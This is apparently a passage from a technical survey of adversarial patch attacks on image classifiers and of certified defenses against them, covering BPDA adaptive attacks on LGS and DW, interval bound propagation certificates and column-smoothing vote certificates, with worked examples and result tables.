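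*Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) describes a patch attack that doesn't use gradients. It randomly changes either the patch's position or its pixels, and keeps the change if it reduces the true class's lead over the highest-scoring other class. New positions are chosen near the current one, within a range that narrows as the search continues. With 20×20 patches on 224×224 photographs and a limit of 10,000 forward passes, the attack succeeded on 87.8% of images against VGG and 79.5% against ResNet, two common network designs. A gradient attack that moved the patch using Rao and colleagues' method reached 98.3% and 82.2%. Random search is still a useful second test because it can succeed where gradients are misleading, and an evaluator can count an image as broken if either attack succeeds.

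Other methods also choose position and content together, but some have aims that don't suit a test of a certificate. *Simultaneously Optimizing Perturbations and Positions for Black-box Adversarial Patch Attacks* (Wei, Guo and colleagues, 2022) uses reinforcement learning to fool face recognition with few queries. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) describes an attack that learns from earlier tries which grid positions are worth revisiting. The attack also enlarges the patch when progress stalls, which could take the patch outside the threat set of a certificate for a fixed patch size. *IAP* (2025) chooses a position partly for how well it hides the patch, which is irrelevant to a certificate.

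### Attacked accuracy against the number of restarts

A single figure for attacked accuracy doesn't show whether more restarts would have lowered it, but a curve of accuracy against restarts can. Suppose that the evaluator counts an image as wrong once the classifier fails on the original or on any patched version. If a restart succeeds on image $i$ with probability $p_i$, the expected accuracy after $R$ restarts is

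$$a(R) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in C} (1-p_i)^R ,$$

where $N$ is the number of test images and $C$ is the set that the classifier gets right without a patch. If the curve is still falling at the last restart, the reported accuracy is too high as an estimate of true robust accuracy. Levine and Feizi report results for 80 restarts only, so their readers can't check this.

A flat curve is weaker evidence, because images with a very small $p_i$ barely affect it. In a hypothetical test set, the classifier makes no errors without a patch. On half the images, one restart in ten succeeds. Another 30% have a single vulnerable position, where half the attempts succeed. The remaining 20% are truly robust.

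| Restarts | 10 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected attacked accuracy | 67.2% | 50.0% | 48.5% | 47.1% | 21.2% |

Between 40 and 80 restarts, accuracy drops by only about seven images in 500. True robust accuracy is 20%, but an evaluator could easily conclude from this small drop that the curve has leveled off near 48%.

Rao and colleagues' results show that using too few steps can also make a network look more robust than it is. The network trained on randomly placed attack patches had an attacked accuracy of 83.6% after 10 steps, 83.3% after 25 and 83.2% after 50. Its accuracy was still 81.9% after 100 steps, but fell to 62.1% after 500 and 42.8% after 1,000.

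An evaluator can get more from the same restarts by continuing after the first success and recording how many of the $R$ restarts succeed on each image. If $k$ succeed, the chance that $r$ restarts picked at random from them include no success is

$$\binom{R-k}{r}\Big/\binom{R}{r} .$$

Averaging this over the images in $C$ gives a smooth curve that doesn't depend on the order of the restarts. The number of images with exactly one success is a rough upper limit on how many more images another $R$ restarts would break. If 16 images have exactly one success in 80 restarts, another 80 should break at most about 16 more.

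For a single image on which all 80 restarts fail, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence only that $p_i$ is below about 3.7%. Even if every try at a vulnerable position were certain to succeed, as many as 28 positions could be vulnerable under this bound. The curve will also be flat if the attack's gradients are useless, because every restart then fails for the same reason.

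## Why a weak attack flatters a defense: two preprocessing defenses

An attack can also fail everywhere because it uses the gradient of the wrong function. Two defenses from 2018, Local Gradients Smoothing (LGS) and Digital Watermarking (DW), each add a step $h$ that cleans up the image before an ordinary network $f$ classifies it, so the deployed classifier is $f(h(x))$. They looked strong largely because the favorable tests mostly used patches tuned against $f$ alone. When Chiang and colleagues tuned patches against $f(h(x))$, accuracy fell sharply.

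### How the defenses clean an image

Naseer, Khan and Porikli (2018), in *Local Gradients Smoothing*, started from the observation that colors inside an adversarial patch change sharply from one pixel to the next. Their defense measures this sharpness at every pixel:

$$\|\nabla x(a,b)\| = \sqrt{\left(\frac{\partial x}{\partial a}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{\partial x}{\partial b}\right)^2},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the horizontal and vertical directions. This "image gradient" compares neighboring pixels and has nothing to do with the gradient of the loss. LGS rescales it to run from 0 to 1 across the image and calls the result $g(x)$. It then divides the image into overlapping blocks of 15×15 pixels and sets $g$ to zero in every block where its average is 0.1 or less, which leaves calm regions untouched. The cleaned image is

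$$\hat{x} = x \odot (1 - \lambda\, g(x)),$$

with $\lambda g(x)$ clipped to lie between 0 and 1. At $\lambda = 2.3$, the strongest setting in the paper, a pixel of value 0.8 with $g = 0.3$ drops to about 0.25, and any pixel with $g$ above 0.43 turns black. Despite its name, LGS darkens the suspicious region more than it smooths it.

LGS appeared to work very well. On the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, LaVAN patches of 42×42 pixels reduced the accuracy of Inception v3 to 11.0% without LGS and to 70.9% with it. LGS reduced accuracy on clean images only from 75.6% to 71.1%.

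Hayes (2018) introduced DW in *On Visible Adversarial Perturbations & Digital Watermarking*. DW computes a saliency map, which measures how strongly each pixel influences the predicted class. In a natural photograph the influential pixels are fairly scattered, but a patch concentrates them in one place. DW selects the pixels above a saliency threshold, fills small holes between them, discards clusters below a minimum area and blacks out the rest. On a clean photograph, it may black out part of the object, which lowered VGG-19's clean accuracy from 74.2% to 65.4%.

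Hayes tested DW on 400 ImageNet images, using patches that covered 2% of the image and were made against the undefended network. DW restored the original prediction for 98% of the successful patches optimized for 90% confidence in a chosen class, but for only 63% of those whose optimization stopped at the first wrong answer. DW found patches more easily when they had a stronger effect on the undefended network, so an attacker who ignores DW and optimizes harder may do worse.

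The paper also tests an attack designed to evade DW by scattering the changed pixels so that they don't form a dense cluster. DW restored only 4.6% of predictions when the attack changed 2% of pixels anywhere in the image, but 91.2% when the same number were confined to 5% of the image. Hayes concluded that an attacker restricted to a small region could not get past the defense. But this attack relied on spreading pixels out, and a compact patch might get past DW in some other way.

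### Getting a gradient through the cleaning step

An ordinary gradient attack doesn't work on a classifier defended by DW. As Hayes pointed out, once the mask covers the patch, the network receives black pixels there whatever the attacker does. The gradient inside the patch is then zero, so a signed step doesn't change the patch.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, introduced a way around this called Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real cleaning step on the forward pass, but replaces it on the backward pass with a similar function that has useful slopes. If the step returns an image close to its input, the simplest replacement is the identity, which returns the input unchanged:

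$$\nabla_x f(h(x)) \approx \nabla_u f(u)\,\Big|_{u = h(x)}.$$

Suppose the cleaning step rounds a pixel to the nearest tenth and the loss is $u^2$, where $u$ is the rounded value. A pixel at 0.34 rounds to 0.3, and the true slope of the loss there is zero because a tiny change to the pixel still gives 0.3. BPDA uses the slope of $u^2$ at $u = 0.3$, which is 0.6, so the attacker raises the pixel. A step of 0.05 takes it to 0.39, which rounds to 0.4, and the loss rises from 0.09 to 0.16.

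In the software library described in *advertorch v0.1* (2019), this takes one line:

```
defense_withbpda = BPDAWrapper(defense, forwardsub=lambda x: x)
```

The forward pass must still use the original preprocessing. Athalye and colleagues found that using the replacement in both directions made the attack far less effective, or useless, because the attacker is then attacking a different classifier. BPDA also tends to need more steps than an ordinary attack, because each gradient is slightly wrong. Levine and Feizi use a related remedy, a softmax surrogate, to attack a classifier that counts votes.

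Chiang and colleagues attacked DW with the identity version of BPDA. The identity is a crude approximation of a step that turns pixels black, but the gradients at those pixels still indicate how the loss would change if those pixels were not blacked out.

For LGS they differentiated through the smoothing formula itself. Selecting blocks with a threshold has no useful derivative, but the formula does. Where the clipping is inactive and the selected blocks stay the same, the effect of input pixel $i$ on cleaned pixel $j$ is

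$$\frac{\partial \hat{x}_j}{\partial x_i} = (1-\lambda g_j)\,[i=j] \;-\; \lambda x_j \frac{\partial g_j}{\partial x_i},$$

where $[i=j]$ is 1 if the two pixels are the same and 0 otherwise. The last term measures how changing one pixel makes LGS darken that pixel or others nearby. An attacker who includes it can look for patches that survive the darkening, or even exploit it.

The identity version of BPDA leaves this term out, which probably helps explain why LGS had seemed resistant. When Naseer and colleagues tried BPDA on 1,000 images, it succeeded on 18% of them with LGS and 88% without a defense, and they called LGS "by far the most resistant to BPDA" of the defenses they compared. Their test also fixed the patch's location and the target class, so a patch with a different location or target class may well have worked on the other 82% of images.

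### The same defenses under an adapted attack

Chiang and colleagues first roughly reproduced the good results with an IFGSM attack that ignores the defense. They then repeated the attack with the defense included in the gradient computation. They placed patches only in the corners of the image. The table gives accuracy under attack on ImageNet.

| Defense | Attack | 42×42 | 52×52 | 60×60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
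| LGS | Ignores the defense | 78% | 75% | 71% |
| LGS | Accounts for the defense | 14% | 5% | 3% |
| DW | Ignores the defense | 56% | 49% | 45% |
| DW | Accounts for the defense | 13% | 8% | 5% |

They used the networks from the earlier work, VGG-19 and Inception v3. They don't state how many images they attacked in this experiment; the 400 they mention are from Hayes's original test. The LGS figures under the adapted attack are close to the 11.0%, 2.8% and 0.8% that Naseer and colleagues had measured for Inception v3 with no defense at the same three patch sizes. The comparison is rough because the attacks differ, but it suggests that LGS gives little, if any, real protection.

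The patch could go anywhere in the MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. Accuracies under attack again come from 400 random images per dataset, and all figures are averages over three models. The last column repeats the attacked accuracy of the undefended networks.

| Dataset, patch | Defense | Clean | Attack ignores defense | Attack accounts for defense | No defense, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2×2 | LGS | 97.4% | 90.0% | 60.7% | 80.1% |
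| CIFAR-10, 2×2 | LGS | 64.9% | 31.3% | 24.2% | 25.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 2×2 | DW | 47.1% | 43.3% | 20.2% | 25.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 5×5 | LGS | 51.2% | 22.1% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 5×5 | DW | 45.3% | 59.3% | 15.6% | 0.4% |

Some combinations are missing because Chiang and colleagues reported only cases where a defense did reasonably well against the attack that ignored the defense. Both defenses depend heavily on settings such as $\lambda$ and the thresholds. Neither original paper gives a method for choosing these settings, so Chiang and colleagues had to tune them by trial and error.

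In three of the five rows, accuracy under the adapted attack is lower than with no defense. On MNIST the gap is almost 20 points. The attack on the undefended networks may have missed many damaging patches, or LGS may let the attacker affect pixels outside the patch. A 2×2 patch can change only four pixels directly, but a sharp contrast inside it can push a whole 15×15 block over the threshold, so that LGS darkens strokes of the digit that the patch doesn't touch.

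Only DW, and only against 5×5 patches, is still clearly more accurate than the undefended networks, at 15.6% compared with 0.4%. Even this difference may not be real, because a better attack could lower the 15.6% further. The 15.6% is already below the 24.9% that Chiang and colleagues certified for their own models, which they trained with interval bound propagation.

### More accurate under attack than without one

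DW's 59.3% accuracy under attack should have raised suspicion even before anyone built an adapted attack, because its clean accuracy was only 45.3%. If both figures come from the same 400 images, the classifier got at least 56 images on average wrong when clean and right when patched. The attacker could have won on each of these by using the original pixels as the patch, so an attack that failed on them was weak. The 14-point gap is too large to plausibly be chance, since the sampling error for 400 images is only about 2.5 points.

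Chiang and colleagues say the reversal happens because DW blacks out part of the object when there is no patch to remove. They also noticed that tuning DW to do better under attack lowered its clean accuracy.

Patch-IFGSM never tests the original pixels, so it misses errors the model already makes on clean images. Counting those errors as well would lower the 59.3% accuracy to 45.3% or less. The adapted attack lowers it to 15.6%, so on about 175 of the 400 images, it found a patch that the attack ignoring DW missed.

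Naseer and colleagues had already published results with the same warning sign in 2018. In their ImageNet tests, DW's accuracy was 52.8% on clean images and 67.7% under attack with 42×42 patches. They attributed the low clean accuracy to DW blacking out the object, but didn't treat the higher accuracy under attack as evidence that the attack was weak.

The results for different patch sizes also suggest that the attack was weak. Accuracy with DW on CIFAR-10 rose from 43.3% with 2×2 patches to 59.3% with 5×5 patches. For a single classifier, a larger patch can never raise true robust accuracy, because an attacker with a 5×5 patch can do anything that one with a 2×2 patch can. The comparison isn't strict, though, because the clean accuracies differ slightly, so the two rows probably use different settings for DW.

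The absence of such oddities is little evidence that a defense works. With LGS and 5×5 patches on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 51.2% on clean images and 22.1% under the attack that ignored the defense. These figures look plausible, but accuracy fell to 0.5% under the attack adapted to LGS.

### Misleading gradients and adaptive attacks

Athalye and colleagues had found the same pattern in defenses against whole-image attacks. Of nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, seven appeared strong because of what the paper calls obfuscated gradients. Some of these defenses had steps with no derivative or a misleading one. Others changed the image or the network at random, so a gradient computed for one random draw was a poor guide to the next. Others used such long computations that the gradient vanished or exploded. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and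 the other partially. For example, they reduced accuracy to zero for defenses that compressed the image or rebuilt it from pieces of clean images.

Athalye and colleagues list several warning signs of this problem, including a one-step attack that beats an iterative one, random guessing that succeeds where gradients fail, and an attack with no limit on its changes that still doesn't reach 100% success. The last test is easy to apply to patches. If the patch covers the whole image, the attacker can replace the picture with one of another class, and any classifier that recognizes the replacement must mislabel the original.

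They mainly recommend using an adaptive attack, which the evaluator designs after the defense is fully specified and with full knowledge of it. They also suggest running several attacks and counting an image as robust only if every attack on it fails.

By 2020 nearly every new defense was tested with an adaptive attack, but the tests were often inadequate. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated or substantially weakened all thirteen recent defenses they studied, almost all of which had been tested adaptively in the original papers. A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defense without adjusting it to the new one. The BPDA test of LGS fits this description. Tramèr and colleagues recommend attacking the whole defense, including its preprocessing. Their successful attacks were simpler than those in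 the original papers, but no single attack would have worked on all thirteen defenses.

Patch researchers have been slow to take this into account. Five years after Chiang and colleagues broke LGS, *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) still describes it as the defense against localized attacks that is most resistant to BPDA.

Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, compared eleven defenses for person detectors. Against patches made for the undefended detectors, LGS raised average precision, a score out of 100 for how well a detector finds people, from 30.7 to 71.6. Adaptive attacks substantially bypassed the existing defenses, though defenses with complex or randomized models were relatively robust. Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks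 with Spectral Decomposition*, criticize NAPGuard, a 2024 defense that trains a detector to find patches, for including no adaptive attack in its original evaluation. They report that NAPGuard is less effective against patches designed to escape its patch detector.

Some defenses fail even against attacks that aren't adapted to them. *IAP* generates inconspicuous patches on the undefended network, then passes them through the defense. These patches had high success rates against all six defenses tested, including DW, while every other attack in the comparison was ineffective against at least one. Against a defense called SAC, they succeeded every time. The best of the other attacks succeeded only 11.6% of the time, so an evaluator using only those attacks would have judged SAC highly robust.

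## Certificates from interval bounds, and attacking them directly

After breaking LGS and DW, Chiang and colleagues built their own certified defense. They compute how far a patch could move each logit, and certify an image if the true class's logit must still be the highest. Their method adapts interval bound propagation (IBP), which *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) had used against whole-image attacks.

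### Pushing intervals through the network

IBP replaces every number in the network with an interval that must contain it. The patch version begins with one patch position. Each color value inside the square gets the interval $[0,1]$, and each value outside gets a zero-width interval at its exact value. These intervals describe exactly the attacker's options at that position.

In a linear layer, each output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. The sum is lowest when every input with a positive weight is at the bottom of its interval and every input with a negative weight is at the top. It is easiest to compute this with the center $c$ and radius $r$ (half the width) of each interval. For a layer with weights $W$ and constants $b$, the new centers and radii are

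$$c' = Wc + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r ,$$

where $|W|$ is $W$ with all minus signs removed. The output intervals run from $c'-r'$ to $c'+r'$. Convolutional layers are also linear, so the same rule applies to them.

Between linear layers, most networks apply a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Its output never falls when its input rises, so IBP simply applies it to both ends:

$$[\,a,\ b\,] \;\to\; [\,\max(0,a),\ \max(0,b)\,].$$

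Repeating these rules layer by layer gives a lower bound $\underline{z}_k(l)$ and an upper bound $\overline{z}_k(l)$ on the logit of each class $k$, for a patch at location $l$. According to Gowal and colleagues, this takes about as much computation as two ordinary forward passes.

### From one position to a certificate

The margin of the true class $y$ over another class $k$ is the difference between their logits. With a patch at $l$, it is at least $\underline{z}_y(l) - \overline{z}_k(l)$. The attacker may choose any location, so the certificate uses the worst one:

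$$\underline{d}_k = \min_{l \in L}\big(\underline{z}_y(l) - \overline{z}_k(l)\big).$$

If $\underline{d}_k$ is positive for every wrong class $k$, no patch at any position can change the prediction, barring rounding error.

Chiang and colleagues tighten the bound slightly by treating the margin, the difference between two logits, as a single weighted sum of the last hidden layer. Suppose a hidden value h lies between 0 and 1, the cat logit is 2h, and the dog logit is h. Bounding the logits separately gives a cat logit of at least 0 and a dog logit of at most 1, so the lower bound on the margin is −1. Bounding the margin directly gives a lower bound of 0, because 2h − h is h.

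For 5×5 patches on CIFAR-10, the certificate needs 784 interval computations per image, or roughly 1,600 ordinary forward passes. That is much less computation than the 12,000 gradient steps of Patch-IFGSM with Levine and Feizi's settings.

### An image that passes and one that doesn't

In a made-up example, a network sorts images of two gray pixels, $x_1$ and $x_2$, into "light" and "dark". The patch covers one pixel, and the attacker chooses which.

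$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2),$$
$$z_{\text{light}} = h_1, \qquad z_{\text{dark}} = 0.5\,h_2 + 0.2 .$$

The image (0.9, 0.8) has true class light. If the patch covers $x_1$, the pixels have centers 0.5 and 0.8 and radii 0.5 and 0. Their sum has center 1.3 and radius 0.5, so it lies between 0.8 and 1.8. Their difference has center −0.3 and the same radius, so it lies between −0.8 and 0.2, and the ReLU raises the lower end to 0. The light logit is therefore at least 0.8 and the dark logit at most 0.3, which gives a margin of at least 0.5.

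The table repeats this for the other pixel and for a second light image, (0.9, 0.4).

| Image | Patched pixel | Light logit | Dark logit | IBP bound on margin | True worst margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.8) | $x_1$ | 0.8 to 1.8 | 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| (0.9, 0.8) | $x_2$ | 0.9 to 1.9 | 0.2 to 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| (0.9, 0.4) | $x_1$ | 0.4 to 1.4 | 0.2 to 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| (0.9, 0.4) | $x_2$ | 0.9 to 1.9 | 0.2 to 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

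The first image gets a certificate because its worst bound is 0.25. The second image's worst bound is −0.1, so it gets no certificate, even though no patch can make the network call it dark. Its light logit falls to 0.4 only when $x_1$ is 0, and its dark logit reaches 0.5 only when $x_1$ is 1. IBP combines these two worst cases, although a pixel can't be black and white at once.

This happens because intervals don't record which values depend on the same pixel. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) gives an even simpler example, a network that computes $x + (-x)$. The output is always 0, but if $x$ lies between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic gives a range from −1 to 1. In the example above, the bound is exact when the patch covers $x_2$, because lowering $x_2$ lowers the light logit and raises the dark one, so both worst cases occur at $x_2 = 0$.

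Patch-IFGSM finds the true worst case for the second image by lowering $x_1$ to 0. The margin there is 0.2 and the loss is $\ln(1+e^{-0.2}) \approx 0.60$, below the 0.69 at which errors become possible. The interval bound can only show that the loss is at most $\ln(1+e^{0.1}) \approx 0.74$, so an evaluator with only these two results couldn't tell whether the image was safe.

### Training on the bound

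The bounds are usually far too loose to certify anything on a network trained in the ordinary way. Chiang and colleagues therefore train the network to make its own certificates succeed. They compute the cross-entropy loss from the worst margins instead of the actual logits:

$$\ln\Big(1 + \sum_{k \neq y} e^{-\underline{d}_k}\Big).$$

No patch in the threat set can produce a higher loss than this bound, so lowering it lowers the limit on what any attack can achieve. Training is unstable if the patch pixels start with their full range, so the intervals start at zero width and widen gradually, over the first 121 of 200 epochs for CIFAR-10.

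Using every position in training takes a lot of computation. For 5×5 patches, each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images needs 784 interval computations on each of the 200 passes, nearly eight billion in total. Chiang and colleagues tried two shortcuts. Random-patch training uses a few positions drawn at random for each image. Guided-patch training has a second network predict the margins at all positions, then draws one position per class, favoring those with low predicted margins. Drawing one per class makes sense because, with ten classes, at most ten positions determine the worst margins.

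The table gives their results for 5×5 patches on CIFAR-10, averaged over three small networks.

| Positions used per image | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, random | 43.6% | 6.1% | 0.6 |
| 5, random | 39.0% | 14.6% | 0.7 |
| 10, random | 38.8% | 18.6% | 0.8 |
| 10, guided | 37.9% | 18.8% | 3.7 |
| All 784 | 33.5% | 22.0% | 45.8 |

The training shortcuts make proofs succeed less often, but any proof that succeeds is still valid because certification always checks every position. Certified accuracy also depends on the kind of network. After training on one random position per image, it was 11.0% for the four-layer convolutional network but only 0.1% for the fully connected one. This is probably because a convolutional network uses the same weights across the whole image, so tightening the bound at one position also helps at others.

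### Attacked and certified accuracy

IBP changes training and verification, but the deployed classifier is an ordinary network. It has no cleaning step or voting, so Patch-IFGSM can use its gradients directly, without a substitute such as BPDA. The results under attack again come from 400 random images per dataset.

| Dataset, patch | Clean, ordinary training | Clean, IBP training | Attacked, IBP | Certified, IBP | Gap in points |
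|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2×2 | 98.4% | 98.5% | 93.9% | 91.6% | 2.3 |
| MNIST, 5×5 | 98.5% | 92.9% | 66.1% | 62.0% | 4.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 2×2 | 66.3% | 48.6% | 45.2% | 41.6% | 3.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 5×5 | 66.5% | 33.9% | 29.1% | 24.9% | 4.2 |

The certified figures are higher than the accuracy of LGS or DW under an adapted attack in every case that Chiang and colleagues tested.

A gap of 4.2 points is about 17 of the 400 attacked images. The certified figures seem to come from a larger set, since the appendix reports values such as 61.97%, which isn't possible with 400 images. Sampling error therefore affects the gaps.

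It is also unclear which networks the figures describe. The caption describes them all as averages over three models, but each certified figure matches a single network in the appendix to within a tenth of a point. The match is the fully connected network for MNIST with 5×5 patches and the four-layer convolutional network for the other three rows. The paper separately reports the averages over all three networks as 91.5%, 60.4%, 39.9% and 22.0%.

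If the attacked figures are averages, these are the numbers to compare them with. With 5×5 patches, the gap would then be 7.1 points instead of 4.2 for CIFAR-10, and 5.7 instead of 4.1 for MNIST. If the attacked figures come from the same single networks as the certified ones, the gaps in the table are correct, but the paper doesn't make clear which is the case.

### Why the gap is small

Even a gap of seven points is small for such a crude bound, mainly because training on the bound makes it tighter. Gowal and colleagues checked this for whole-image attacks by comparing IBP with a much slower solver that is close to exact. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255, IBP failed to certify 68.44% of the images and the solver failed on 67.96%. The difference was larger at 2/255, where IBP failed on 55.88% and the solver on 49.98%.

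Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, measured the effect on the intervals themselves. They defined tightness as the width of the narrowest possible output intervals divided by the width that IBP computes, so 1 means the bound is exact. They estimated it for very small changes to each image. For a four-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 images attacked at 8/255, tightness was 0.007, meaning IBP's intervals were about 140 times too wide. Training the same kind of network with IBP raised it to 0.977.

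Mao and colleagues also worked out when the bound is exact for a two-layer network without ReLUs. The condition is that when a pixel affects an output through several hidden values, all of these effects must change the output in the same direction. In the two-pixel example, $x_2$ meets this condition for the margin but $x_1$ doesn't, since raising $x_1$ can raise both logits, which have opposite effects on the margin.

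This condition probably helps the attack too. If raising a pixel always moves the margin in the same direction, the slope has the same sign everywhere, so Patch-IFGSM's steps move the pixel straight to its most damaging value. Training on the bound may therefore narrow the gap by making certificates easier to prove and the worst patches easier to find. The attack can still miss some of these patches. Gowal and colleagues show a digit on which a whole-image gradient attack failed with 200 steps and 10 restarts, although an exhaustive search found a change that fooled the network.

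On networks without this training, IBP proves much less. *Robustness Verification against Adversarial Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation* (Nakagawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2026) treats the patch's position as part of one optimization problem instead of checking positions one by one. On a small MNIST network trained on attacked images, this method verified 91 of 100 digits, while CROWN-IBP, which combines IBP with a tighter bounding method, verified only 2. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because CROWN-IBP had to allow for changes to the whole image. The task was also easier than Chiang and colleagues' task, because the patch covered one four-pixel square in a fixed grid, could change it only slightly, and had to produce one particular wrong class.

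### The cost in clean accuracy

IBP training did not reduce clean accuracy for 2×2 patches on MNIST, but for 5×5 patches on CIFAR-10 it cut clean accuracy from 66.5% to 33.9%. Part of this loss is unavoidable if a patch can hide what distinguishes one object from another, but the interval bound adds to it. Mao and colleagues show how restrictive exact bounds are. If two linear layers combine into a 10×10 matrix with no zeros, exact bounds require the signs of one row and one column (19 of the 100 entries) to determine all the other signs. The network can therefore represent far fewer functions. In their comparison at 8/255, IBP training gave 42.2% clean accuracy, against 69.3% for training on attacked images.

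Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, note that the leading training methods for whole-image certificates still use IBP, and that the resulting networks are generally far less accurate on clean images than ordinary ones. They recommend comparing methods across the whole range of trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy, because a single setting can mislead. The training shortcuts of Chiang and colleagues show such a trade-off. Using one random patch position per image instead of all 784 gave the small networks ten points more clean accuracy but 16 points less certified accuracy.

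The shortcuts are most useful for training larger networks. Chiang and colleagues estimated that all-patch training of a network with five wide convolutional layers would take almost 15 days. Training with 20 random positions per image took 15.4 hours and produced their best model for 5×5 patches on CIFAR-10, with 30.3% certified and 47.8% clean accuracy. Clean accuracy after ordinary training was about 89%. They report no attack on the certified model, so the only upper bound on its true robust accuracy is its clean accuracy, 17.5 points above the certified figure.

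Larger images are a bigger obstacle because the number of patch positions grows with the image's area. Chiang and colleagues thought their method was unlikely to scale to ImageNet. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) also describes IBP as limited to low-resolution images, and voting-based defenses as the mainstream approach.

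## Certificates from counted votes, and why they give no gradient

Interval bounds track the effect of a patch through every layer of the network and get looser with depth. Levine and Feizi certify images without analyzing the network's layers. Their classifier divides the image into overlapping parts, classifies each part separately and counts the results as votes. A small patch touches only some of the parts, so it can change only some of the votes, and a class with a large enough lead is certain to win.

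### How a band votes

In column smoothing, the version that worked best, each part is a vertical band, $s$ pixels wide and as tall as the image. A single network, the base classifier, handles all the bands. Its input is the size of the image, with every pixel outside the band set to a "null" value. The input has six color channels instead of three, so that null can't be confused with black or any other real color.

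A band can start at any column and wraps around at the right edge. With $s = 4$ on CIFAR-10, the band starting at column 31 is columns 31, 32, 1 and 2. An image $w$ pixels wide therefore has $w$ bands, or 32 for CIFAR-10.

For each band, the network computes softmax scores and votes for every class whose score is at least $\theta$. (The main text applies this threshold to the logits, but the exact definition in the appendix uses softmax scores.) If $\theta = 0.3$ and a band scores 0.45 for cat and 0.35 for dog, both classes get a vote. If no class reaches 0.3, the band abstains. The prediction is the class with the most votes over all bands, and ties go to the class with the lower index.

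Abstaining helps a lot on MNIST, where a narrow band often contains only black background. The best certified accuracy on 5,000 validation images was 22.2% when every band had to vote for its highest-scoring class, and 53.2% with the threshold. On CIFAR-10, where every band shows part of the photograph, the threshold raised certified accuracy only from 57.4% to 58.1%.

Block smoothing uses $s \times s$ squares instead of bands and takes one vote for each of the $h \times w$ positions in an image of height $h$ and width $w$. An $m \times m$ patch can touch $(m+s-1)^2$ of these squares. The rest of the method is the same.

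### The proof by counting

Suppose that a patch covers columns $i$ to $i+m-1$. A band starting at column $x$ covers columns $x$ to $x+s-1$. The two overlap exactly when

$$i-s+1 \;\le\; x \;\le\; i+m-1 ,$$

which is true for $m+s-1$ values of $x$. Wrapping around the edge doesn't change this number. For every other band, the network receives exactly the same input with or without the patch, so the votes are the same too.

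Let $n_k(x)$ be the number of votes for class $k$ on the original image $x$, and $n_k(x')$ the number on the patched image $x'$. Each band gives a class at most one vote, so the patch can change the count for any class by at most $m+s-1$. In the worst case, every touched band takes a vote from the winner $c$ and gives one to a rival $k$. The lead then shrinks by two votes per band:

$$n_c(x') - n_k(x') \;\ge\; n_c(x) - n_k(x) - 2(m+s-1).$$

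If the right-hand side is positive for every rival, $c$ still wins. If it is zero, the worst case is a tie, and $c$ wins only if it has the lower class number. The classifier can therefore issue a certificate when

$$n_c(x) \;\ge\; n_k(x) + 2(m+s-1) + [c > k] \quad \text{for every } k \neq c,$$

where $[c>k]$ is 1 if $c$ has the higher class number and 0 otherwise.

The proof makes no assumptions about the network or how strongly the patch affects a score. It needs only the vote counts on the original image, which the classifier already computes to make its prediction. Counting the votes takes 32 forward passes on CIFAR-10, compared with roughly 1,600 for the interval certificate.

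The formula depends on the patch's width but not its height, so a certificate for 5×5 patches also covers a strip five pixels wide that runs from the top of the image to the bottom. A patch 24 pixels wide and one pixel high touches 27 of the 32 bands when $s = 4$. A certificate would then require a lead of at least 54 votes, which no image could have.

### Three vote counts

On CIFAR-10 with $s = 4$, a 5×5 patch touches $5 + 4 - 1 = 8$ bands, so the winner needs a lead of 16 votes. The table shows three made-up images that the classifier labels "cat", with "dog" as the closest rival. Cat has the lower class number.

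| Cat votes | Dog votes | Lead | Worst case with a patch | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 7 | 18 | 17 to 15 | Yes |
| 24 | 8 | 16 | 16 to 16, and cat wins the tie | Yes |
| 22 | 8 | 14 | 14 to 16 | No |

If the second image had 24 votes for dog and 8 for cat, it would get no certificate, because cat would win the tie.

The third image may still be robust. To change its prediction to dog, the attacker has to reduce cat's lead by at least 15, because cat wins a tie. A single patch must therefore turn at least seven of eight neighboring bands from cat to dog, and in the eighth it must at least remove a vote for cat or add one for dog. But the two outermost bands each contain only one column of the patch, or five pixels. The original votes may also make this impossible for every set of eight neighboring bands. *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers*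 (Metzen and Yatsura, 2021) certifies more images by counting the votes separately for each patch position.

### Certified and clean accuracy

Levine and Feizi chose $s$ and $\theta$ on validation images and then measured accuracy on separate test images, 5,000 each for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for ImageNet.

| Dataset, patch | $s$ | $\theta$ | Bands touched | Lead needed | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
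|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5×5 | 2 | 0.3 | 6 of 28 | 12 | 96.5% | 52.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 5×5 | 4 | 0.3 | 8 of 32 | 16 | 83.8% | 57.6% |
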